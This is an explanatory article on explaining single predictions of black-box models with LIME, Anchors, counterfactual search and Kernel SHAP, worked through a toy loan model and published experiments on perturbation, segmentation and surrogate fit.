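# Explaining a single prediction of a black-box model: LIME, Anchors and counterfactual search

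## Explaining one prediction of a model that can only be queried

LIME, Anchors and counterfactual search are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. All three alter the input, run the model on the altered copies and compare the outputs. They don't need access to the model's code or parameters, so they apply equally to a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a credit-scoring model behind a company's web form. LIME appeared in 2016, the standard account of counterfactual search in 2017 and Anchors in 2018.

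A black box, in this setting, is a model that someone can query for outputs but whose inner workings are not used in the explanation. Whether a model is a black box depends on a person's access to it, so a lender's engineers may be able to read every parameter of a model that is a black box to loan applicants. The instance is the single input whose prediction needs explaining.

### A small loan model

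An invented lender makes the terms concrete. Its model takes two numbers, an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands. It approves the loan if income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20, and refuses otherwise. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

f(income, debt) = 1 if income ≥ 50 and debt ≤ 20, and 0 otherwise.

Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 100 and their debts from 0 to 40, and the two are independent. Real applicants are not like this, but these assumptions keep the arithmetic short. Of the applicants, 62.5% earn enough and 50% owe little enough, so the model approves 0.625 × 0.5 = 31.25%. It refuses a loan to applicant A, who has an income of 44 and a debt of 12, and approves one for applicant B, who has an income of 56 and the same debt.

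The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. On a chart with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the approved applicants fill a rectangle in the lower right corner. The boundary consists of the rectangle's left side (income 50, debt up to 20) and its top (debt 20, income from 50 up). A and B are on opposite sides of the left edge. The boundary of an image or text model runs through thousands of dimensions, so nobody can draw it. The loan rule is deliberately simple so that readers can check an explanation of A's refusal against it, although the explanation method itself uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

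### Local explanations and fidelity

The lender's rule, written out, is a global explanation because it covers the model's behaviour on every input. A local explanation gives the reasons for the model's decision on one input. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction as one of the main ways to classify explanation methods.

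An accurate global explanation of a model can still mislead about a particular case. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Compounds containing an epoxide, a reactive ring of three atoms, generally do, and for most of them the local explanations showed that the epoxide pushed the prediction towards causing mutations. In steroids, the epoxide's influence was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. Toxicologists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect. A single importance score for epoxides, averaged over all compounds, would have hidden that the model had also learned this exception.

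Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the black box does. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) measured it for decision trees grown by TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a tree to imitate it. The tree and the network gave the same answer on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, depending on which of four tasks they were tested on. Accuracy is a separate measure, the percentage of cases the tree classifies correctly. On the task with the lowest fidelity, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the tree's accuracy was 87.6%, slightly higher than its fidelity.

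If a tree matches a network on 86 cases in 100, the tree doesn't show which 14 differ, so the average is little help to someone who needs to explain one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object in *Anchors* that users of a whole-model imitation draw wrong conclusions because they cannot tell where it holds. Local methods have a narrower aim. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, requires only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the instance. A feature's importance there may differ greatly from its importance elsewhere. The definition does not specify how close to the instance a point must be to count as near.

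### Why work from outputs alone

Outsiders can often only query a model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that companies have reason to keep a model closed to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to prevent applicants from learning the rules and gaming them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on how outsiders can audit AI systems, adds cybersecurity as a reason. It also points out that some auditors never contact the company they are auditing, and so get no cooperation from it.

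The same paper argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the finished model, and that query access is more useful than some kinds of access that sound more revealing, such as the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the architecture without its parameters. Each of these is compatible with many finished models, which can differ in accuracy and fairness, so none of them determines how the deployed system behaves. In the paper's car-safety analogy, query access lets the auditor crash-test the car, and access to the parameters also lets the auditor inspect every component.

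Even access to a model's parameters may help less than one would hope. Wachter and colleagues counted 941 weights in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from only three inputs (race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score). No layperson could follow how the network gets from those inputs to its prediction.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for ignoring a model's internals even when they are available. A model-agnostic method, one that works on any model, lets a team pick whichever model predicts best and replace it later without teaching its users a new kind of explanation. The explanation can be in words even if the model computes on lists of numbers that stand for words. It also lets the team compare models of quite different types.

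The LIME paper compares two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The one that scored higher on held-out posts, with 94% correct, was much the worse of the two. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person could spot this problem at once by reading a handful of explanations, but not by looking at the accuracy score.

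Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a readable model is preferable if it is just as accurate, and that law or ethics may demand an exact explanation in some domains, which rules out a black box. Lending comes close to being such a domain. Martens and Provost reported in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* in the early 2010s that regulators required credit-scoring systems to justify every decision, often before the system went live. Lenders therefore kept to linear models with a few well-understood variables, even where more flexible models predicted better.

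### What outputs cannot settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what an investigator loses by relying on queries instead of white-box access, which includes access to the weights, the internal activations and the gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes). A real system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the investigator must guess which ones are relevant, and the conclusions depend on that guess. Queries tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The investigator also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter screens the inputs or outputs, for example, the queries show only the combined behaviour of the filter and the model. A developer who knows which queries are coming can also correct the outputs for those queries without fixing the underlying flaw.

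Queries cannot distinguish two models that return the same output on every input, however differently the models work inside. Baehrens and colleagues note that, in the variant of their method that uses only predicted labels, classifiers that agree on all the labels receive exactly equal explanations. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor who suspects a model of reaching acceptable decisions by improper reasoning would want to tell the two models apart. Yet theorists of feature attribution, which divides credit for a prediction among the features, consider the same property a merit and call it implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include it among the properties by which they compare methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The property makes sense from applicant A's side, because two lenders whose models always make the same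 decisions treat A the same way.

Sarpong and Commey also argue that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions. In their scheme, LIME's most important assumption is its perturbation distribution, the rule for drawing altered copies of the input. An explanation built from queries therefore depends partly on which queries are used, and Casper and colleagues make a similar point about audits.

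Another mistake is to read an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. Martens and Provost distinguish between how the world works, how a model works in general, and how it works on a particular instance. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. This believer may indeed trust the person less under another star sign, but we cannot conclude anything about Capricorns from that. Likewise, an explanation of A's refusal describes the lender's model and does not establish whether applicants like A repay their loans.

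### Earlier methods

Most of the ideas behind these methods existed before 2016. Craven and Shavlik had shown that queries alone are enough to build a readable imitation of a whole network. Baehrens and colleagues instead explained single predictions. For a model that outputs a probability p(x), they explained the prediction for an input x₀ with the gradient ∇p(x₀), which gives the rate at which p changes as each feature increases slightly. This fails where the output is flat, and the loan model's output is flat everywhere except at the boundary because it is only a yes or no.

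Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed why altering one feature at a time is not enough. In the logical expression 1 OR 1, the result is still certain to be 1 if either input is hidden, so a method that hides one input at a time gives neither input any credit. They instead considered every subset of the features. With both inputs hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4; revealing either input, or both, raises it to 1. They split this gain of 1/4 using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, and each input receives 1/8.

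Martens and Provost worked on web pages that advertisers do not want to appear beside. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the page's class. Removing six words, including "welcome", stopped one page from being classified as adult content. The word "welcome" puzzled them until they recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age. Wachter and colleagues consider this approach the most similar to their own, but note that it does not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income, or even to adding words.

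### Three questions about one prediction

LIME explains a prediction with a list of weights that show how much each feature counted. It takes the weights from a simple model fitted to the black box near the instance. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge before acting on the prediction. For applicant A, the list would have two entries, one for income and one for debt.

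Anchors is useful to someone who wants to know what was enough for the prediction. It returns a rule that is true of the instance and under which the model almost always gives the same prediction, whatever the remaining features are. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one loan, a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was sufficient for the prediction "bad loan". For another, the rule for "good loan" combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Unlike a list of weights, such a rule shows which other applicants it covers.

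The last question is what smallest change would have altered the outcome, and it is the one a refused applicant is most likely to ask. Counterfactual search returns a counterfactual, which is an input close to the instance that receives a different, specified outcome. The opening example in Wachter and colleagues is also a loan, refused to an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. More generally, the model returned score p when certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes how the decision depended on facts outside the model, and does not reveal the model's internal logic. They want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A single counterfactual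 may not be enough, because the applicant may be unable to make that change when a different one would also have worked, so they suggest giving people several.

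## How the input is split up and altered

LIME and Anchors explain a prediction in terms of parts of the input that a person can recognise. Someone has to decide what counts as a part and what replaces the parts left out of an altered copy of the input, and both decisions affect the explanation.

### Interpretable features

A model's own features, such as the three colour values of every pixel in an image, are often unreadable to people. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish these from interpretable features, the parts people can understand, into which LIME splits the instance. In a text these are the words, and in an image they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm outlines. In a table they are usually value ranges, so an explanation can refer to "income between 40 and 60" rather than just income.

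LIME represents each altered copy of the instance as a vector with one entry per interpretable feature, 1 if the copy keeps the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The original instance is all ones. The black box doesn't accept these vectors as input, so LIME must also turn each one into an actual text, image or table row. For example, the Anchors paper uses the review "This movie is not bad". The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) drops the fourth word, so LIME gives the model "This movie is bad". The vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) produces "movie bad".

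An explanation can't express anything that the split leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No selection of patches explains that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

### Table rows

A survey of LIME's variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), describes tables in the same way as text: a feature that is switched off receives a randomly drawn value or a fixed reference value. The default code works in the opposite order. It draws a complete new row first and works out the ones and zeros afterwards, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out for numerical features:

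1. Cut each feature at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four ranges, or bins, with a quarter of the data in each. Note the mean and variance of the values in every bin.
2. For each feature separately, pick one of the four bins at random, all equally likely.
3. Draw a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, with the bin's own mean and variance.
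4. Write 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise.

In the loan example the income bins are 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100, and the debt bins are 0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and 30–40. Applicant A, with an income of 44 and a debt of 12, is in the second bin for both. Three possible copies look like this, with A and B for comparison:

| | Income | Debt | On/off vector | Model's decision |
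|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 44 | 12 | (1, 1) | refuse |
| Copy 1 | 47 | 33 | (1, 0) | refuse |
| Copy 2 | 71 | 16 | (0, 1) | approve |
| Copy 3 | 88 | 5 | (0, 0) | approve |
| Applicant B | 56 | 12 | (1, 1) | approve |

A and B have the same vector, although the model refuses one and approves the other, because the income threshold of 50 falls in the middle of a bin. Each feature stays in A's bin with probability 1/4, so only 1 copy in 16 shares both ranges with A and 9 in 16 share neither. (LIME gives the less similar copies less weight when it fits its surrogate.)

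Anchors tests a rule, so it needs copies that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's features fixed and take the remaining values together from a row of real data. To test the rule "income between 40 and 60" for applicant A, Anchors would keep the income in that range and use the debt of some past applicant. Anchors therefore needs access to training data when it explains tables, according to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source library that includes the method. An outsider with only a lender's web form may not have any. LIME can work with less, since its user can enter the bin edges, means and variances directly.

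### Words

For text, LIME deletes words. If a word occurs three times, LIME deletes all three occurrences together, whereas Anchors treats each occurrence as a separate part.

The Anchors paper and its released code replace words differently. The paper's method replaces each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech, favoring words of similar meaning. This keeps the sentences coherent. By default, the released code gives each word outside the rule a 1/2 probability of being replaced with the token "UNK", for "unknown". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out this discrepancy in *A Sea of Words* and add that the official release lacks the paper's scheme, though it can fill the gaps with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words.

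The default, which replaces words with "UNK", can leave very few copies of a sentence to test a rule on. Suppose the rule for "This movie is not bad" is that "not" and "bad" are present. Each of the other three words either stays or becomes "UNK", so there are only eight possible copies, all equally likely, ranging from the original sentence to "UNK UNK UNK not bad". The paper's scheme would test the same rule on many different sentences. Two people who report Anchors explanations may therefore have used quite different perturbation distributions, and a reader can't tell unless each person states which one they used.

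### Image patches

The LIME paper greys out the image patches that are switched off. LIME's default code now fills each of these patches with its own average colour (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026, *Inpainting Insights*). Anchors keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another photograph.

Ribeiro and colleagues used the overlay to explain why the image classifier Inception-V3 recognised a beagle. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still classified some copies as a beagle with more than 90% confidence, including dogs without legs, dogs under water or in the sky, and a dog with a human body. They call the images bizarre and the distribution quite unrealistic, but they learnt from the images that features a person would think essential to a beagle, such as legs, are not so essential to the network.

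### Copies unlike anything in the training data

In the loan example, income and debt are independent, so LIME can draw them separately and every copy is a believable applicant. Suppose the lender adds a third column for monthly income, which is always a twelfth of yearly income. LIME still picks a bin for each column separately, so in three copies out of four the two incomes land in different quarters of their ranges. One such applicant might earn 90 thousand a year and 2 thousand a month. Even when the quarters match, the monthly figure is almost never exactly a twelfth of the yearly one. Applicants with mismatched incomes cannot exist, so the model's training data contained none.

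Anchors draws the rest of the row as a whole, which solves only part of this problem. The debt and monthly income come from the same person and fit together. But if the rule fixes yearly income between 40 and 60 and the row comes from someone who earns 90, the copy again has two contradictory incomes. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle for feature attribution. A missing feature can be drawn from its overall distribution or from its distribution given the remaining features, and the two are equivalent only when the features are independent.

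Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the problem on a breast cancer dataset in which a tumour's mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. The test flagged any altered copy that was further from the real tumours than 90% of a separate set of real tumours were. It flagged 66.4% of copies when the noise added to the two measurements was independent, and 11.7% when the noise followed their correlation. For radius and texture, whose correlation is only about 0.31, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3% respectively.

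Preserving correlations doesn't keep values within possible limits. Burger also altered census records that included capital gains and losses, neither of which can be negative. About 73% of the copies broke a physical limit under either kind of noise. If a person has zero in both columns, noise makes each value negative with probability 1/2, so at least one is negative with probability 3/4. Drawing complete records from a person's 150 nearest neighbours in the data produced no violations. LIME's default bins also prevent such violations because they end at the lowest and highest training values, but they don't keep related columns consistent.

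If the aim is to explain what the model does, it is not obvious why unrealistic copies of the input should matter. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this question for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. For a single trained model, Hase and colleagues are not convinced by the usual objection, which is that nobody can tell whether a model does worse on altered inputs because information was lost or because the inputs are strange. They argue that, in this case, replacing the features is plainly what changed the output.

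One objection to using unrealistic inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learnt from its data. Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of single words, and the explanation method replaces the word with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that placeholder, which must come largely from the random starting weights and the training settings. Two models could therefore learn the same thing about every real word and still receive different explanations. More generally, explanations can be misleading when a model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs.

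A counterfactual can be unrealistic too, for example by describing an applicant who could not exist.

### How much the replacement matters

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, on two classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They removed the same words under every scheme, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with a placeholder or stopped the model from attending to them. Deleting the words gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than the best scheme for RoBERTa on film reviews. Setting the words' internal representations to zero gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than the placeholder for BERT on the same task.

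The most natural-looking scheme filled the gaps with words from a language model and averaged the predictions over different fillings. It was among the least accurate, often trailing the best scheme by more than 10 points. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that inputs are further from the training data. That inference is doubtful here, because the new words add evidence of their own. If the language model replaces "dull" with "moving", the review becomes more favourable, and a good classifier should change its answer.

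Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on altered inputs as well, by adding to each batch a second version of every text with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement schemes. Only the model's developer can do this, and it produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a black box already in use.

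These figures show how the altered copies affect the model's accuracy. Burger measured their effect on the explanations, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and 250 people from the census data. One set of explanations used copies drawn from each person's nearest real neighbours, and another used LIME's sampler with binning switched off. An anomaly test flagged 4.2% of the first set of copies and 35.9% of LIME's, compared with 10.1% of real people the test had not seen. In 90% of cases, the two explanations gave the largest weight to different features.

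In Burger's other comparisons, a fresh draw from the same neighbours changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling every column among the neighbours, which breaks the links between features but keeps each feature's values, changed it in 20.4%. So broken links are probably not the main cause of the 90%. LIME's sampler also draws from the whole population instead of from people similar to the instance, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the broken links.

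For images, how the picture is divided can matter as much as what fills the hidden patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues tested this in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), applying LIME to a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page and measured the correlation between its rankings of the patches, where 1 means the same ranking every time. Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, scored 0.432, and SLIC, another common one, scored 0.792. Boxes drawn around blocks of text scored 0.933, and a plain grid of four by four squares scored 0.975.

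Much of this comes from the number of patches, because each weight is easier to estimate when there are fewer of them. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with a 30-by-10 grid, the score fell to 0.615. A repeatable ranking can still be a poor one. In a second test, they started from a blank page and restored the patches in order of importance, which should bring the prediction back quickly if the ranking is right. The text boxes scored 0.764, better than the four-by-four grid at 0.589 and Quickshift at 0.080.

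The choice of patches also determined whether LIME exposed a flaw in the model. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and models learn to rely on the codes alone. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages. With text boxes as patches, LIME ranked the code as the most important part of 15 pages. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding background, so an analyst using it would probably have missed the problem.

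### Filling the gaps with generated content

Generative models can fill gaps in an input with plausible content. The case for using them is strongest when many parts are removed at once. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on three tasks. LIME deletes about half the words in an average copy of the input, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

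Pham and colleagues then used BERT to fill the gaps where LIME removes words. To test the explanations, they removed the highest-ranked words from the data and retrained the classifier, reasoning that accuracy should fall most if those words were the important ones. LIME with BERT did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME on this test, but slightly worse when they compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted.

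Pham and colleagues also found a fault in a simpler method that replaces one word at a time with BERT's suggestions and averages the results. When the first word of "hot air balloons" is hidden, BERT gives "hot" a probability close to 1, so the replacement is nearly always the original word and the prediction hardly changes. The method therefore gives "hot" a weight near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. The weight stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's final layer three times.

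The same paper shows that a test can favour one replacement scheme. Explanations based on deletion scored better when the test deleted important words, and the BERT-based method scored better when the test replaced them using BERT. An evaluation that alters inputs the same way as the method it evaluates is therefore weak evidence for that method.

Newer work uses much larger language models. In *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps and must leave all other words unchanged. It writes 20 copies of each text, half meant to keep the original label and half meant to push the prediction towards another. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts and measured how often an explanation ranked a word that people had highlighted above one they had not, where guessing would score 0.5. On film reviews it scored 0.681 and ordinary LIME scored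 0.510. The differences were larger for detecting hate speech (0.627 against 0.336) and ungrammatical sentences (0.598 against 0.255). Deletion suits this last task poorly, since nearly every copy that LIME produces is ungrammatical too.

These gains are hard to attribute to fluent text alone, because the method also selects likely important words to mask and changes how it weights the copies. The language model is also given a target label, so its own associations between words and sentiment influence the copies. That could make an explanation match human highlights better without describing the classifier more accurately, since the classifier may rely on words no person would highlight. Pham and colleagues, who gave BERT no target label, saw no such improvement.

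Mihaila and colleagues also compared their method with LLiMe, in which a language model paraphrases the whole text freely. LLiMe scored 0.439 on film reviews, below ordinary LIME. They attribute this to paraphrases changing wording, syntax and tone together, so the surrogate can't separate the effects of each change on the prediction. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

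Using a generator also takes time. LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation with Claude, and LLiMe took 11 hours for the 150 texts. Results vary with the choice of generator. Switching to GPT-4.1 lowered the score on film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578.

Lindl and colleagues tried to explain a network's classification of a photograph as "band-aid", filling the hidden patches with each of eight fixed colours, including black and several averages. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first. A patch filled with a colour close to the original hides very little, and its outline can still reveal what was there.

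They then used LaMa, a neural network that paints in missing regions to match their surroundings, and the band-aid came first. Segmentation often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its patch, and in a picture of rose hips, this rim was enough for LaMa to paint the rose hips back in. Enlarging each missing region by a few pixels solved the problem.

The painted copies scored 6.7 on a standard measure of how much a set of images differs from real photographs (lower is better), while LIME's flat-coloured copies scored 30.5. An older painting network scored 56.5, worse than flat colour, so generated content is not always more realistic. LaMa's explanations did somewhat better than LIME's in a test that cropped each of 100 images to its highlighted region and ran the classifier again. They were slightly less consistent between runs (0.852 against 0.889 on a scale up to 1), possibly because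 the content painted into one gap depends on which other patches are missing. Each explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for LIME.

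## How LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME's weights come from a surrogate, the simple model it fits near the instance. The surrogate is nearly always a weighted sum. For each altered copy of the instance, it adds a constant and the weights of the interpretable features that the copy keeps. LIME chooses the weights so that these sums are close to the black box's outputs, especially for the copies most similar to the instance.

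### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box. L is the loss, which grows as g's outputs depart from f's near x. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Without it, a surrogate for a long document could give a weight to every word, and nobody could read the result. The definition also allows other kinds of surrogate, such as a decision tree with its depth as the penalty. For a weighted sum, the loss is

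L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies, where z is a copy in the form the black box accepts and z′ is its on/off vector. If the black box chooses between several classes, f(z) is the probability of one of them, and LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class.

The factor πₓ(z) is the copy's closeness weight, which the LIME paper sets with an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

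D is the distance between the copy and the instance, and σ is the bandwidth. The closeness weight is 1 for an unaltered copy, 0.37 at a distance of one bandwidth, and 0.02 at two.

For the loan table, LIME measures distance between on/off vectors, and its usual bandwidth for two columns is 1.06. The formula gives a closeness weight of 0.41 to copies 1 and 2, which each fall outside one of applicant A's ranges, and 0.17 to copy 3, which falls outside both. A copy identical to applicant B would have a weight of 1, because B's vector is the same as A's.

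In the LIME paper, Ω caps the number of features the surrogate can use. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best surrogate under this cap would mean trying every set of K features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100, so LIME finds an approximate solution instead.

### The algorithm and its default settings

The published algorithm has five steps:

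1. Draw N on/off vectors and build the text, image or table row that each one stands for.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Compute each copy's closeness weight.
4. Select K features with Lasso, a kind of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty all the weights are zero. As the penalty eases, features enter the sum a few at a time, and LIME stops when K are in.
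5. Discard the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and refit the K features by least squares, counting each copy according to its closeness weight.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mostly on the black-box model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about 10 minutes.

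The official software package, lime, departs from the published algorithm in several places. For tables, it draws 5,000 copies by default and sets the bandwidth to 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. An explanation has at most 10 features unless the user asks for a different number. Lasso is an optional way to choose those features. By default, the package adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all of them and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty is 1, too small to matter when the closeness weights of 5,000 copies add up to hundreds or thousands. For images, the defaults are 1,000 copies and a bandwidth of 0.25.

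### What a weighted sum loses

Suppose a sentiment model gives the phrase "not bad" a positive score of 0.9. It scores "not" alone at 0.2, "bad" alone at 0.1, and a text with neither word at 0.5. These are all the copies LIME can make by deleting words, so we can fit the simple model by hand. For simplicity, we weight all four equally.

The surrogate's weight for "not" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, which is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. For "bad" it is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. The four scores average 0.425, so the surrogate's constant must be 0.225 to give the same average.

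| Copy | Black box | Surrogate | Black box minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 0.625 | +0.275 |
| "not" | 0.2 | 0.475 | −0.275 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.375 | −0.275 |
| neither word | 0.5 | 0.225 | +0.275 |

The surrogate's prediction differs from the black box's score by 0.275 on every copy. Its R² is about 0.22, which means it reproduces about 22% of the variation in the black box's scores.

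The words "not" and "bad" interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. Alone, "not" lowers the score by 0.3 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4. When both are present, the score is 1.1 higher than the sum of those effects would predict. A weighted sum has no term for the pair, so the fit adds half of the 1.1 to each word's weight, which changes −0.3 to +0.25 and −0.4 to +0.15. Someone who reads only the weights would probably guess that "bad" on its own raises the score.

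Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. The lime package computes R² for every explanation, but its standard list and bar chart show only the feature weights. A reader who saw the R² of 0.22 would have had reason not to rely on the weights for "not" and "bad".

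R² also depends on how the copies are weighted. If the copies missing one word count 0.41 and the copy missing both counts 0.17, as in the loan example, the surrogate's weights become about 0.48 for "not" and 0.38 for "bad". R² rises to 0.60, even though the black box and the interaction between the words haven't changed. The surrogate is now within 0.1 of the score for "not bad" but off by 0.55 on the empty text, which now counts for little.

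Mediocre fits are common on real data too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions of whether 120 people in a census earned over $50,000. With binning switched off, the median R² was 0.545, and one explanation in five fell below 0.5. The default binning raised the median to about 0.62. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared LIME with HF-LIME, a variant that allows a curved surrogate, and found that HF-LIME's errors were smaller and less variable across several datasets and types of classifier. However, a curved surrogate is harder to summarize with one number per feature, and that simple summary is most of LIME's appeal.

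LIME's explanation can change even when R² stays almost the same. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three broad ranges before passing it to the forest. LIME's weight for age typically changed about three times as much as it did between two runs on unchanged data, but the median R² only fell from 0.545 to 0.544.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression of the same form as LIME's can compute Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched on, taken over every order in which the features can be switched on one after another.

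The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it lowers the score by 0.3, and "bad" then raises it by 0.7. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the score by 0.4, and "not" then raises it by 0.8. The averages are +0.25 for "not" and +0.15 for "bad", the same as in the equally weighted fit. With more features, the two methods usually give different results.

Lundberg and Lee call their regression Kernel SHAP. It has no complexity penalty, and it replaces LIME's closeness weight with

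π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where M is the number of features, s is the number switched on in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. For the five words of "This movie is not bad", a copy with one or four words left has a weight of 0.2, and a copy with two or three has 0.067. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and to the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on both.

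The formula follows from three requirements on the feature weights. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the black box's output on the instance. Missingness requires a feature absent from the instance to get zero weight. Consistency requires that a feature's weight not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements when the surrogate is a weighted sum. LIME's distance and bandwidth are chosen by rule of thumb, and its explanations can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The equally weighted surrogate above violates local accuracy because it gives "not bad" 0.625 instead of 0.9.

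Kernel SHAP's numbers, in contrast, always add up to the black box's output. Here, 0.5 for the empty text plus 0.25 and 0.15 is 0.9. The user also doesn't have to choose a bandwidth. Unlike LIME, however, Kernel SHAP does not weight copies by how close they are to the instance, so a copy with four of its five words deleted counts as much as a copy with only one deleted. The explanation compares the instance with an input that has everything removed, and does not prioritise the black box's behaviour close to the instance.

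Kernel SHAP's surrogate still doesn't show the interaction between "not" and "bad". It gives "not" alone a score of 0.75, where the black box gives 0.2, and it overshoots "bad" alone by the same 0.55. All of its error falls on these two copies, which it doesn't have to match. Patel found that the values added up to the prediction to within rounding error in all 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations, but points out that the method guarantees this and that it is not evidence of stability.

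When features are missing, Lundberg and Lee in principle use the model's expected output given the remaining features, but in practice they approximate it, for example by treating the features as independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, how "absent" is defined is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. Computing the values exactly for M features takes 2^M copies of the input, so beyond a couple of dozen features Kernel SHAP, like LIME, uses a random sample.

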